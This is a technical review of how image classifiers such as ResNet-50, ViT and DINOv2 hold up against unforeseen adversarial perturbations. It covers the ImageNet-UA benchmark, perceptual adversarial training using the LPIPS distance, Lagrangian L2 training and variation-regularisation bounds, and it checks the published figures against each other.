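ViT stands for vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. DINOv2 is a family of vision transformers trained on a very large collection of unlabelled images.

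Adversarial training improves the ResNet-50's accuracy on all eight attacks, whichever norm the training uses. But ConvNeXt-V2-large, which had no adversarial training, has the best score in the table. It gets every image wrong under the L∞ attack, yet its UA2 score is nearly twice that of the L∞-trained ResNet-50. Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that Lp robustness and unforeseen robustness are correlated but distinct, and that L2 training is a better baseline than the more popular L∞ training.

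The averages make the case for L2 training look stronger than it is. The L2-trained ResNet-50 leads the L∞-trained one by 3.9 points, but all of that lead comes from JPEG, where the L2 network gets 39.7% and the L∞ network 6.9%. On the other seven attacks, they average 10.2% and 10.4% respectively. The 6.9% is odd, since the L∞-trained ConvNeXt-base and ViT-base get 39.0% and 52.6% under JPEG.

On CIFAR-10, neither L2 nor L∞ training scores consistently higher. In one comparison by Kaufmann and colleagues, L2 training scores 45.8% and L∞ training 41.5%. With a thousand times as much training data, produced by an image generator, the scores are 51.2% and 51.5%. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) ran the eight core attacks at medium strength on two of their own CIFAR-10 networks. The L2-trained network averages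 49.6% and the L∞-trained one 51.4%. L2 training again does better under JPEG, by 10 points, but worse under Snow, Pixel, Elastic and Kaleidoscope.

### Random effects and optimised ones

The same eight effects can also be applied at random settings, without a search. Kaufmann and colleagues compared the scores from both versions with results on ImageNet-C, which tests models on random corruptions and reports their error as mCE (lower is better).

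| ResNet-50 with | mCE | Random effects (%) | UA2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.7 | 55.2 | 1.6 |
| AugMix | 65.7 | 59.1 | 3.5 |
| DeepAugment | 61.1 | 60.2 | 3.0 |
| Mixup | 69.2 | 59.9 | 4.8 |
| L2 training | 89.0 | 43.2 | 13.9 |
| L∞ training | 85.1 | 40.6 | 10.0 |

AugMix, DeepAugment and Mixup, which vary or blend the training images, all lower the ImageNet-C error and raise accuracy under random effects. Adversarial training raises that error and lowers that accuracy, but gives by far the highest accuracy when the attacker optimises the effects. So accuracy under the random versions tracks common-corruption scores, while the optimised versions behave more like Lp attacks.

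The optimisation also has to use gradients. Keeping the worst of 1,000 random settings per image left accuracy at 74.1%, while the gradient search reduced it to 7.2%.

Kaleidoscope is a partial exception. On a sample of 1,000 images, an ordinary ResNet-50 gets over 74% under random JPEG, Pixel and Snow, close to its clean accuracy of 75.2%. Under random Kaleidoscope, before any search, it gets 6.3%. An L∞-trained Swin-small, another kind of transformer, gets 10.2%. For these networks, adding random polygons causes most of the accuracy loss, so their Kaleidoscope scores measure tolerance of clutter more than resistance to an attacker.

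### How secure is DINOv2's lead?

Kaufmann and colleagues give two sets of figures for DINOv2. A short summary table lists 27.7% accuracy under the L∞ attack and a UA2 of 27.2%, while the full table lists 15.3% and 27.7%. The summary table is almost certainly wrong, because a separate set of L∞ tests also gives 15.3%, and the eight accuracies in the full table average 27.7%.

Those L∞ tests raise a more serious doubt, because the ordinary search was failing to find images that fool DINOv2. The researchers repeated the attack at 4/255 with two stronger searches from AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks that set their own step sizes. DINOv2's accuracy fell from 15.3% to 0.0%, while that of the L∞-trained ResNet-50 fell only from 38.9% to 33.8%. The earlier results already showed signs of the problem. Raising the limit from 2/255 to 8/255 roughly halved the ResNet-50's accuracy, from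 46.8% to 23.9%, but lowered DINOv2's only from 16.7% to 14.4%, even though a much larger perturbation set should contain many more images that fool the model.

The core attacks use the same ordinary search, and Kaufmann and colleagues report no stronger version of them. A stronger search seems most likely to lower accuracy under JPEG, because JPEG is also an L∞ attack, applied to frequency coefficients instead of pixels. If a better search reduced DINOv2's 14.3% accuracy under JPEG to zero and nothing else changed, its UA2 would be 25.9%, 0.1 points above that of the L∞-trained ViT-base.

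If every published accuracy is correct, DINOv2 leads the ViT-base by 1.9 points, but the gap varies widely between attacks, and each model does better on some of them.

| Attack | DINOv2 (%) | ViT-base, L∞ training (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 14.3 | 52.6 | −38.3 |
| Elastic | 42.6 | 26.3 | +16.3 |
| Wood | 39.7 | 47.2 | −7.5 |
| Glitch | 17.7 | 13.8 | +3.9 |
| Kaleidoscope | 46.2 | 8.1 | +38.1 |
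| Pixel | 17.2 | 11.9 | +5.3 |
| Snow | 14.2 | 27.1 | −12.9 |
| Gabor | 29.9 | 19.5 | +10.4 |
| Mean | 27.7 | 25.8 | +1.9 |

Without Kaleidoscope, the ViT-base would lead by 3.3 points. Without JPEG, DINOv2 would lead by 7.7.

The eight differences have a standard deviation of 22.5 points, so their mean has a standard error of about 7.9 points (22.5/√8). A 95% interval for the mean, using the t distribution for eight values, runs from roughly −17 to +21 points. On this evidence, either model could do better against a ninth attack.

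Kaufmann and colleagues chose the eight attacks for diversity and for effectiveness against models of all sizes, but the calculation treats them as independent random draws from a larger population, which nobody has defined. Choosing for diversity may spread the differences more widely than random draws would, which would make 7.9 too large. If the attacks that matter in practice work by mechanisms missing from all nineteen, 7.9 is too small, by an amount that can't be calculated.

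This uncertainty disappears if only the eight attacks matter. The remaining randomness comes mostly from the search's starting points and is small. For two ResNet-50 models, UA2 had a standard deviation of at most 0.1 points over five random seeds. But a benchmark of unforeseen attacks is meant to indicate how models handle attacks outside the list, and the variation between seeds greatly understates the uncertainty about that.

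L∞ training raises the ResNet-50's UA2 by 8.4 points, well above the standard error of 2.3 from the same calculation. L2 training scores 3.9 points higher than L∞ training, but this lead is smaller than its standard error of 4.2.

The 2025 results show how much the choice of attacks can matter. Dai and colleagues added a penalty to L∞ training to discourage the network from changing its outputs under random noise. Average accuracy rose from 48.7% to 51.6% over twelve attacks, but fell from 51.4% to 50.8% over the eight core attacks among them. Much of the overall gain came from StAdv, a warping attack on which accuracy rose from 6.3% to 42.3%. Accuracy fell slightly on Elastic, even though that attack is adapted from StAdv.

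### Two gains on CIFAR-10

Kaufmann and colleagues also built a CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark, which takes less compute to run, and used it to look for defences that do better than plain Lp training.

PixMix is a data augmentation method that blends training images with fractals and other intricate patterns. Used alone, it gives a UA2 of 15.0%, although on a smaller network than the others here. Added to L∞ training, it raises UA2 from 37.3% to 45.1% at 4/255 and from 41.4% to 47.4% at 8/255. Clean accuracy also rises, by 2.1 and 2.8 points respectively, which is unusual for a change that improves robustness. PixMix uses none of the test attacks, so it complies with the rules. However, training on overlaid patterns may help prepare a network for Wood or Gabor, and an average over the eight attacks can't show whether the gain is concentrated there.

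The other gain comes from the Meta Noise Generator, a method that learns which perturbations to train on so that one network resists L1, L2 and L∞ changes together. It reaches 51.1%, which is 11.3 points above an L∞-trained network at 39.8%. The paper's appendix reports this gain, but the main text compares the method with an L2-trained network at 21.4%, a gain of almost 30 points, and wrongly calls that network "the best Lp baseline".

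The gain may be even smaller, because it falls to 5.3 points when measured against another L2-trained network in the paper, which scores 45.8%. The baseline that scores 21.4% looks suspect. Its clean accuracy is 95.5%, almost the same as the 95.8% of a network with ordinary training, while the network that scores 45.8% has a clean accuracy of only 82.3%, even though it trained against L2 changes half as large. Something probably went wrong in the training or labelling of the weaker baseline. The networks trained on generated images score 51.2% and 51.5%, matching the Meta Noise Generator using a single norm.

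### What the ranking leaves mixed together

Without specialists, UA2 does not show how much robustness was achievable under each attack. For example, the L2-trained ResNet-50 gets 0.3% accuracy under Kaleidoscope. L2 training may not carry over to polygons, or perhaps no ResNet-50 could be robust to them, and we would need a specialist's accuracy to find out which.

A plain mean also lets a few attacks dominate the ranking. Among the ten models for which Kaufmann and colleagues print full results, accuracy ranges from 0.0% to 52.6% under JPEG and from 0.0% to 46.2% under Kaleidoscope, but only from 0.3% to 17.2% under Pixel. A large relative improvement on Pixel can therefore affect the mean less than a modest change on JPEG.

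The 2019 specialists all shared one architecture, as did the 48 models in the study. The 2023 ranking mixes networks of different sizes, designs and training data, and these differences affect UA2 at least as much as the defence does. With L∞ training at 4/255, a ResNet-50 scores 7.9%, a ConvNeXt-base 22.3% and a ViT-base 25.8%. Switching from the ResNet-50 to the ViT-base therefore adds 17.9 points, while giving the ResNet-50 this adversarial training adds 6.3.

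Some of the paper's comparisons separate these influences better. For example, ConvNeXt-V2 differs from ConvNeXt-V1 in its self-supervised pretraining (learning from images without labels) and in one type of layer.

| Parameters | ConvNeXt-V1 UA2 (%) | ConvNeXt-V2 UA2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| About 28 million | 5.1 | 9.8 |
| 89 million | 9.7 | 14.9 |
| 198 million | 10.6 | 19.1 |

DINOv2 is always better than the first version at equal size, and larger networks are better within each version. None of these networks was adversarially trained. DINOv2 benefits from both a large network and large-scale pretraining, so its top ranking can't be credited to any single defence method.

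A backbone that does well in one test may not do well in another. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* adapted 40 pretrained backbones to six small datasets, using two adversarial losses and three fine-tuning procedures. Convolutional networks, which include ConvNeXt, were generally more robust to unseen perturbations than transformers. On ImageNet-UA, however, the L∞-trained ViT-base, a transformer, beats the L∞-trained ConvNeXt-base, though the guide used different perturbations and training conditions. One of the guide's two losses did better overall, but its lead was clearest in large models, so the gap between two defences may change with the backbone.

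Restoring the specialists would help with the first of these problems, and it is feasible on a small scale. To study how defences can adapt to new attacks, Dai and colleagues trained a separate ResNet-18 against each of twelve attacks, including all eight core ones, on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Networks like these could provide the missing denominators for that dataset and architecture. For the full ImageNet, someone would have to adversarially train a network on 1,000 classes for every combination of attack and architecture in the ranking.

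## Perceptual adversarial training and test attacks that lie inside its training set

A defender who can't list the attacks in advance may still assume that an attacker will avoid changes people would notice. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, built a defence on this assumption. Ideally, its perturbation set would contain every image x′ with d*(x, x′) ≤ ε*, where d* is how different two images look to a person and ε* is the point at which people start to see a difference. Nobody can compute d*, so the defence uses a distance computed by a neural network instead.

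### The LPIPS distance

The distance is called LPIPS, for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity. It compares a network's internal activations for two images. Each layer of a convolutional network produces a grid of activations, with a short list of numbers at every position, one number per channel. The calculation has three steps:

1. Rescale the list at each position to length 1.
2. Divide each layer's values by √(w·h), where w and h are the width and height of its grid, so that large layers don't dominate.
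3. Join all the layers into one long list, φ(x).

The distance is the straight-line distance between the two long lists:

d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂

Suppose a network has one layer with a 2 × 2 grid and two channels, and the activations at one position change from (3, 4) to (4, 3) while the rest stay the same. Rescaling each pair to unit length gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which are 0.28 apart. Dividing by √4 gives an LPIPS distance of 0.14. If the activations had doubled to (6, 8) instead, the distance would be zero, because rescaling removes their overall strength.

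Laidlaw and colleagues mostly compute LPIPS from five layers of AlexNet, a small image classifier from 2012. Activations in these layers are never negative, so two rescaled lists of them are at most √2 apart, and the LPIPS distance over all five layers is at most √10, or about 3.2.

### The attack and the training loop

The attack looks for the image that most confuses the classifier f within an LPIPS bound:

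max over x′ of L(f(x′), y), subject to d(x, x′) ≤ ε

Here L is the classifier's score for the best wrong class minus its score for the correct class y. Projected gradient descent is awkward in this set, because finding the nearest allowed image means solving another problem that involves a neural network. The strongest attack in the paper, the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA), replaces the hard limit with a penalty:

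max over x′ of [ L(f(x′), y) − λ · max(0, d(x, x′) − ε) ]

The penalty is zero inside the bound and grows with distance outside it. The search starts with λ = 0.01 and multiplies it by ten whenever the result lies outside the bound, for up to five rounds. If the image is still outside the bound, a final step moves it back inside.

Perceptual adversarial training uses these images in the usual min-max training. It generates them with a faster version of the attack that raises λ on a fixed schedule and omits the final step, so some training images lie outside the bound. It also attacks only images that the network already classifies correctly, which raises clean accuracy but loses some robustness.

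The developer must choose which network supplies φ. In the externally bounded version, a separate, fixed AlexNet supplies it, so the perturbation set stays the same throughout training. In the self-bounded version, the classifier's own activations define the distance, so the set changes as the classifier learns.

### How well LPIPS matches human judgement

To check the distance against human perception, Laidlaw and colleagues showed crowdworkers a photograph and an attacked copy for one second each, with a short blank in between, and asked whether they were the same. They collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs, covering seven attacks at three strengths. When the two images were identical, workers called them different 4.1% of the time.

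The mean AlexNet distance for each attack and strength correlated at 0.94 with the share of pairs that workers called different. Plain L2 distance did worse than even LPIPS from an untrained network. LPIPS therefore seems a reasonable common scale for different kinds of attack. However, a correlation between averages doesn't show that people overlook every change within a given bound. At an AlexNet bound of 0.5, workers noticed 27% of LPA's changes and 9% of those made by a second perceptual attack. At a bound of 1, they noticed 45% of LPA's.

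The attack strengths for ImageNet-100 were also chosen using the study, but they only roughly match in how noticeable the changes are. At the medium strengths used in the tests, workers noticed between 11% and 17% of the pixel, JPEG and warping changes, compared with 42% of the colour changes.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100

The CIFAR-10 tests used ResNet-50 networks and four attacks: L∞ at 8/255, L2 at 1, the warping attack StAdv and the recolouring attack ReColorAdv. Union accuracy is the share of images that a network classifies correctly under all four attacks. All results are percentages.

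| Training | Clean | L∞ | L2 | Warping | Recolouring | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 86.8 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 | 54.5 | 1.0 |
| L2 | 85.0 | 39.5 | 47.8 | 7.8 | 53.5 | 4.0 |
| Warping | 86.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 53.9 | 5.1 | 0.0 |
| Recolouring | 93.4 | 8.5 | 3.9 | 0.0 | 65.0 | 0.0 |
| All four, average loss | 86.8 | 39.9 | 39.6 | 20.3 | 64.8 | 14.7 |
| All four, worst loss | 84.0 | 25.7 | 30.5 | 40.0 | 63.8 | 21.4 |
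| Perceptual, self-bounded | 82.4 | 30.2 | 34.9 | 46.4 | 71.0 | 21.9 |
| Perceptual, AlexNet | 71.6 | 28.7 | 33.3 | 64.5 | 67.5 | 27.8 |

Networks trained on a single attack nearly always fail under at least one of the others. The most informative comparison is with the network trained on the worst of all four attacks, since its developers knew every attack in the test. The self-bounded network matches its union accuracy, with slightly lower clean accuracy and about a quarter of the training time. The AlexNet version is 6.4 points better on the union, but its clean accuracy is 12.4 points lower. Perceptual training therefore did about as well as training on the test attacks, but the evidence that it did better is weak.

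On ImageNet-100, Laidlaw and colleagues added JPEG as a fifth attack.

| Training | Clean | L∞ | L2 | JPEG | Warping | Recolouring | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 81.7 | 55.7 | 3.7 | 10.8 | 4.6 | 37.5 | 0.5 |
| L2 | 75.3 | 46.1 | 41.0 | 56.6 | 22.8 | 31.2 | 12.3 |
| All five, one at random | 78.6 | 38.3 | 26.4 | 61.3 | 1.4 | 32.5 | 0.9 |
| Perceptual, self-bounded | 72.6 | 45.0 | 37.7 | 53.0 | 51.3 | 45.1 | 32.5 |
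| Perceptual, AlexNet | 75.7 | 46.8 | 41.0 | 55.9 | 39.0 | 40.8 | 25.5 |

The L2 network and the AlexNet version of the perceptual network have almost the same clean accuracy, so comparing them is fair. They also perform almost identically under L∞, L2 and JPEG attacks. The perceptual network's union accuracy is twice as high because it resists warping and recolouring better.

The only ImageNet-100 network trained on all five attacks was trained on one of them, chosen at random, in each step. This was the only multi-attack method practical for the researchers on ImageNet-100, and it is weak. On CIFAR-10 it reached a union accuracy of 0.7%, against 21.4% for training on the worst attack. The ImageNet-100 results therefore don't show how perceptual training compares with a strong defence built for the same attacks.

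The paper also reports that perceptual training nearly doubled mean accuracy on unseen attacks on CIFAR-10 and raised it by around 15 points on ImageNet-100. These gains appear too large. For networks trained on one attack, the published means match the summed accuracies on the other attacks divided by the total number of attacks, which counts accuracy on the training attack as zero. On CIFAR-10, the L2 network averages 33.6% over its three unseen attacks, not the 25.3% given in the paper. The AlexNet version of perceptual training averages 53.6% on the same three. On ImageNet-100, the L2 network averages 39.2% over its four unseen attacks, and the two perceptual networks average 45.6% and 48.6%. The union accuracies don't have this problem.

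On CIFAR-10, perceptual training beat the specialists under warping and recolouring. Laidlaw and colleagues suspected that the specialists had trained on too narrow a range, and retrained them at twice the distortion size. Their accuracy rose from 53.9% to 76.1% under warping and from 65.0% to 81.2% under recolouring, well above either perceptual network. UAR divides a defence's accuracy by the specialist's, so under warping the AlexNet version would score 120 against the original specialist and 85 against the retrained one.

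### Coverage or extrapolation?

Dai and colleagues objected in 2022 that the perceptual attack, the strongest one tested, already covers much of what the other attacks cover. Let S(x) be the perceptual set and W(x) the set of small warps. If W(x) lies inside S(x) for almost every image, the warping adversary is foreseen, even though no one used a warping attack in training. Good accuracy under warping then shows that S was broad enough to include small warps. Extrapolation would mean resisting warps outside S.

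Laidlaw and colleagues describe Lp and warping attacks as nearly contained in the perceptual set, and regard this as a strength. They show that LPA succeeds on almost every ImageNet-100 image where an L2 or warping attack succeeds. This is weak evidence of containment, because the attacks may perturb the same image in quite different ways. An attack that succeeds on nearly every image will also succeed on nearly all the images where any other attack does, whether or not their perturbation sets overlap.

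Changing the training bound gives better evidence. The rows below are for AlexNet-bounded training on CIFAR-10. The first row comes from Dai and colleagues, and the others come from Laidlaw and colleagues.

| Training bound | Clean | L∞ | L2 | Warping | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.6 | 38.8 | 44.3 | 5.8 | 2.1 |
| 0.7 | 80.0 | 35.5 | 41.3 | 33.2 | 16.7 |
| 1.0 | 71.6 | 28.7 | 33.3 | 64.5 | 27.8 |

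With a bound of 0.5, perceptual training protects against warping no better than L2 training does. As the bound grows, accuracy under warping rises steeply while accuracy under both pixel attacks falls. Larger bounds therefore don't make the network more robust in general. They seem to help with warping because more of the warps fall inside the training set.

Coverage can't be the whole explanation, though, because Dai and colleagues raised accuracy under warping from 5.8% to 44.9% by adding a penalty called variation regularisation while keeping the bound at 0.5. Having a test attack inside the training set also guarantees very little here, because the network is not robust across that set. The network trained with a bound of 1.0 classifies only 9.8% of images correctly under LPA at 0.5. Even if every warp lay inside that smaller set, accuracy under warping could be anywhere above 9.8%.

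### How to measure containment

Laidlaw and colleagues measured how far the CIFAR-10 test attacks moved images. The mean AlexNet distance over all four attacks was 1.13, 13% beyond the training bound of 1. For the self-bounded network, it was 0.88, 76% beyond the bound of 0.5. By these figures, the average test image lies outside the training set, although the objection implies that it should lie inside.

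However, the networks trained on larger perturbations than the stated bound allows, because the fast attack doesn't pull images back within it. When the researchers added that step to self-bounded training, union accuracy fell from 21.9% to 5.8%. This was close to the 4.9% they got without the step at a bound of 0.4, so the real bound was about a quarter larger than the stated one. If the same holds for the AlexNet version, its real bound was about 1.25, and the average test image was within it.

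An average distance also can't show how many images are inside. Four images at distances of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 1.8 have a mean of 1.13, and three of them are within a bound of 1. Four images at 1.13 have the same mean, and none are. A more useful measure is the share of attacked images that fall within the training bound:

C(A) = (1/n) · Σ 1{ d(xᵢ, xᵢ′) ≤ ε }

Here xᵢ′ is the version of image xᵢ that attack A produces against the finished network, and the bracket is 1 if that version lies within the bound and 0 otherwise. Several details affect the result:

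- The distance must come from the network that defined the training set. The same change measures about twice as far with AlexNet as with a ResNet-50.
- For a self-bounded network, the distance also depends on the stage of training. A warp could start outside the set and end up inside as the network learns to respond to it less.
- The bound should reflect the distances that training images actually reached.
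- Each attack needs its own share, since a pooled figure could hide one attack that is entirely outside.

Suppose 90% of recoloured images and 20% of warped ones fall inside the training bound. The recolouring score would then mostly measure robustness to perturbations that training covered. For warping, a tester could report accuracy separately for images inside and outside the bound. High accuracy on the images outside it would be evidence of extrapolation, at least over the distances tested.

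### Why a broad training set is still useful

A training set that already contains the unknown attacks is useful to a defender, since it doesn't matter in deployment whether a network resists a warp because it trained on similar ones or because it generalised from other attacks. Attacks that look equally mild to people have very different Lp sizes, so training on an Lp ball large enough to contain them all would ruin accuracy. Laidlaw and colleagues found that the five attacks on ImageNet-100 have similar LPIPS distances, so one moderate LPIPS bound can cover them all.

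This defence of the method is strongest if the developer chose the bound without looking at the test attacks, which is doubtful here. Laidlaw and colleagues say they gave the self-bounded version a smaller bound because the test attacks' images had smaller distances under its network. The choice matters a great deal, since raising the AlexNet bound from 0.5 to 1.0 increases union accuracy from 2.1% to 27.8%. A developer without the test attacks would have to choose the bound some other way, perhaps from the human study.

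The protection is also limited because, according to Laidlaw and colleagues, the perceptual set excludes changes such as a bright patch stuck on a road sign, which is visible but leaves the sign's meaning intact.

Visible attacks are therefore a harder test. In the 2023 version of their benchmark, Kang and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet-UA. The best Lp-trained network had a UA2 of 22.6% and the perceptually trained network had 26.2%, a relative gain of 16%. The gain over L2 training was proportionally similar in the original ImageNet-100 tests, where mean accuracy over all five attacks rises from 39.5% to 44.7% or 46.4%.

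Some of the eight attacks, such as Kaleidoscope and Wood, are easy to see and probably lie mostly outside the perceptual set. Others, such as JPEG and Elastic, are closer to the original tests. As with PixMix, the average doesn't show which attacks account for the gain.

### The Lagrangian method and its L2 norms

Perceptual training differs from Lp training in its distance and in its use of a penalty instead of a hard limit. *Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training*, a 2021 paper by Azizmalayeri and Rohban, argues that the penalty matters more. Its training attack keeps a penalty but replaces LPIPS with the ordinary L2 norm:

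max over δ of [ L(f(x + δ), y) − λ‖δ‖₂ ]

The attack has no bound ε. It takes five steps, with λ rising and the step size shrinking on the same schedule for every image. Images that the network classifies correctly with high confidence get large perturbations, while those it confidently misclassifies get almost none.

Azizmalayeri and Rohban also argue that a fixed λ limits how quickly the loss can rise when an attack is slightly larger than those in training, because increasing the L2 size by a small amount Δ raises the worst-case loss by about λΔ. They estimate this slope as 0.38 for their network, 0.76 for perceptual training and 0.86 for L2 training. An increase of 0.1 would raise the loss by about 0.04, 0.08 and 0.09 respectively. The argument applies only to small differences in size.

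Each method was tuned to similar clean accuracy, about 80% on CIFAR-10 and 70% on ImageNet-100. The new method averaged 55.4% over seven unseen attacks and corruptions on CIFAR-10, against 49.4% for perceptual training. On ImageNet-100 it averaged 40.5% against 37.4%. About two-thirds of the CIFAR-10 lead comes from JPEG and random Gaussian noise, on which plain L2 training does nearly as well as the new method. Perceptual training did better under warping, at 45.3% against 41.6%. The results suggest that LPIPS isn't essential, but they don't isolate the effect of replacing it, because the new method also drops the bound and halves the number of steps.

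To defend their choice of test attacks, Azizmalayeri and Rohban measured the average L2 norm of each attack's changes on their CIFAR-10 network. They present the variety of norms as a sign that the attacks are diverse, and the "slightly larger" norms of the test attacks as a sign that the test is fair, although some of those norms are far larger.

| Attack or corruption | Mean L2 norm | Accuracy (%) |
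|---|---|---|
| Their training attack | 1.31 | – |
| L2 | 1.00 | 54.2 |
| JPEG | 2.07 | 61.4 |
| Recolouring | 2.18 | 69.1 |
| Warping | 3.67 | 41.6 |
| Gaussian blur | 5.68 | 62.4 |
| Elastic | 7.87 | 36.8 |
| Gaussian noise | 12.39 | 52.9 |

These norms don't show whether the test attacks lie inside the training set. The method doesn't train on a fixed L2 ball, so one can't simply count how many test images fall inside it. Its training perturbations have an average norm of 1.31 and vary from image to image, so a warp of size 2 might be larger than anything the network saw for one photograph and well within range for another. A larger norm also doesn't necessarily make a test harder. Blur changes the image more than five times as much as the L2 attack does, yet the network classifies blurred images more accurately.

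The norms are even less informative about perceptual training, because its set has no L2 limit. A warp with an L2 norm of 3.67 could be far outside the range of the Lagrangian training attack and still fall within an LPIPS bound of 1. The same warping test might then measure extrapolation for one defence and coverage for the other, even though neither was trained on a warping attack.

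## What theory says about perturbation sets the learner does not know

If a network resists warps that were not in its training set, exposure to them during training can't be the reason. Theorists have looked for guarantees by studying how far a network's features move when the input changes and what a learner can find out by querying an attacker.

### Variation and the bound

Suppose a model is trained against a set of perturbations S, and the attacker uses a larger set T that contains S. The extra perturbations raise the model's expected worst-case loss from L_S to L_T. Earlier theory dealt with the other source of added loss, which is new images. In their 2022 paper on unforeseen attacks, Dai and colleagues gave what they believe is the first bound on L_T − L_S.

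They split a network f into a feature extractor h, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a top classifier g, which turns that list into class scores, so that f(x) = g(h(x)). The variation of h over a perturbation set N is

V(h, N) = E over x of [ max over x₁, x₂ ∈ N(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂ ]

For each image, one finds the two perturbed versions whose features are furthest apart, and then averages these distances over all images.

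The bound also needs g and the loss to be Lipschitz, which means that their outputs never move more than a fixed multiple of the distance their inputs move. Call the multiple σ for g and ρ for the loss. Theorem 4.2 then says that if the learning algorithm produces features with V(h, T) ≤ v, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training examples, then with at least the same probability

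L_T(f) − L_S(f) ≤ ρσv

To prove this for one image x with label y, let x₁ be the worst image in T(x) and x₂ the worst in S(x).

1. The loss is Lipschitz, so the losses at x₁ and x₂ differ by at most ρ‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖.
2. The top classifier is Lipschitz, so this is at most ρσ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖.
3. S lies inside T, so x₁ and x₂ are both in T(x), and their features can be no further apart than the furthest pair in T(x).

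Averaged over images, the loss over T exceeds the loss over S by at most ρσV(h, T). For example, if ρ = 1, σ = 2 and the variation V(h, T) is 0.3, a network with a loss of 0.5 over S has a loss of at most 1.1 over T.

This bound doesn't depend on S, so it stays positive even when T equals S and the true gap is zero. Dai and colleagues therefore prove a tighter version. For each image in T(x), it finds the image in S(x) with the closest features, then uses the largest of these feature distances in place of the variation. This version falls to zero when the sets are equal. It can also be used to judge how difficult a test set is for a given network, because a warp outside the training set does little harm if its features are close to those of some image inside it.

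### The expansion function

A developer who doesn't know T can't measure V(h, T), but can measure V(h, S). An expansion function s connects them. It must satisfy s(V(h, S)) ≥ V(h, T) for every extractor h that the learner might choose. It must also be increasing, never be smaller than its input, and shrink to zero as its input does. If such a function exists, the bound becomes

L_T(f) − L_S(f) ≤ ρσ · s(V(h, S))

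An example with two-pixel images shows when a suitable function s exists. Suppose the extractor is linear, h(x) = (3x₁, x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are now the two pixel values, and the L2 ball has radius 0.1 in training and 0.3 in the test. In the training ball, the features are furthest apart when the first pixel changes by −0.1 in one perturbed copy of an image and by +0.1 in another. The variation is then 0.6, compared with 1.8 in the test ball. Tripling the radius triples every distance for any linear extractor, so s(z) = 3z works for all of them.

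Now suppose training changes only the first pixel, by up to 0.1, while the attacker may change both pixels by that much. The extractor h(x) = (0, 5x₂) ignores the first pixel, so its training variation is 0, but its test variation is 1. Since s(0) must be 0, no expansion function exists. One does exist if the extractors are restricted to the form h(x) = (w₁x₁, w₂x₂), with neither weight more than three times the other. The test variation is then at most √10 times the training variation, so s(z) = √10 · z works.

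Dai and colleagues prove a general version of this for linear extractors. If the most that an extractor stretches any direction is at most B times the least, a linear expansion function exists from any Lp ball to its union with another Lp ball. On CIFAR-10, their formula gives a slope of about 3.5B from the L2 ball of radius 0.5 to its union with the L∞ ball of radius 8/255. They say it is unclear whether an expansion function exists for deep networks.

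The condition depends on T, so nobody can check it without knowing T. Even if T is known, measurements on a few hundred networks can't establish that the condition holds for every network that training might produce. A developer who doesn't know T can still lower V(h, S). Because s is increasing, this lowers the bound, if one exists, whatever the exact form of s. But the developer won't know whether the bound exists or how much it falls.

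### Variation regularisation

Dai and colleagues turned this idea into a training method. Variation regularisation adds the variation over S to the adversarial training loss, with a weight λ:

min over f of (1/n) Σ [ max over x′ ∈ S(xᵢ) of L(f(x′), yᵢ) + λ · max over x′, x″ ∈ S(xᵢ) of ‖h(x′) − h(x″)‖₂ ]

To compute the penalty, the training code starts from two random perturbations of the same image and uses projected gradient descent to push their features apart, which requires no label. In the main experiments, h is the whole network, so the features are the class scores. The extra search can make training take three times as much computation as ordinary adversarial training.

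The experiments used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and ImageNette. The training attack was either L∞ changes of up to 8/255 or L2 changes of up to 0.5. The test attacks were L∞ at 12/255, L2 at 1, the warping attack StAdv and the recolouring attack ReColorAdv. The table gives ResNet-18 results in per cent, without and then with the penalty. The warping column gives the percentage of images the model classifies correctly under both warping and the training attack, and the union column gives the percentage it classifies correctly under every attack.

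| Dataset, training attack | Clean | Training attack | Warping | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 88.5 → 85.2 | 66.7 → 67.4 | 0.8 → 34.4 | 0.3 → 11.8 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 82.8 → 72.9 | 47.5 → 48.8 | 4.4 → 18.6 | 2.5 → 12.6 |
| ImageNette, L2 | 88.9 → 85.2 | 85.0 → 83.1 | 1.3 → 18.0 | 0.0 → 6.8 |
| ImageNette, L∞ | 80.6 → 78.0 | 49.6 → 50.8 | 34.3 → 42.4 | 25.7 → 31.8 |
| CIFAR-100, L2 | 60.9 → 51.5 | 36.0 → 38.3 | 1.8 → 5.1 | 0.4 → 3.1 |
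| CIFAR-100, L∞ | 54.9 → 49.0 | 22.7 → 25.0 | 4.0 → 5.0 | 2.4 → 3.5 |

Union accuracy rises in every row, while clean accuracy falls by roughly 3 to 10 points. Across three random seeds on CIFAR-10, the gains were far larger than the variation between seeds. But most of the improvement on CIFAR-10 is against warping, and the L∞-trained network does no better against L2 changes (24.9% without the penalty and 24.4% with it). On CIFAR-100, the union accuracies are still close to zero.

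Choosing the weight λ is also difficult, because the best value for the test attacks isn't the best for the training attack. On CIFAR-10, a developer who chose λ by accuracy under the training attack would get a union accuracy of 9.3% with L2 training and 8.3% with L∞ training. This choice keeps most of the gain, so the method doesn't depend heavily on access to the test attacks.

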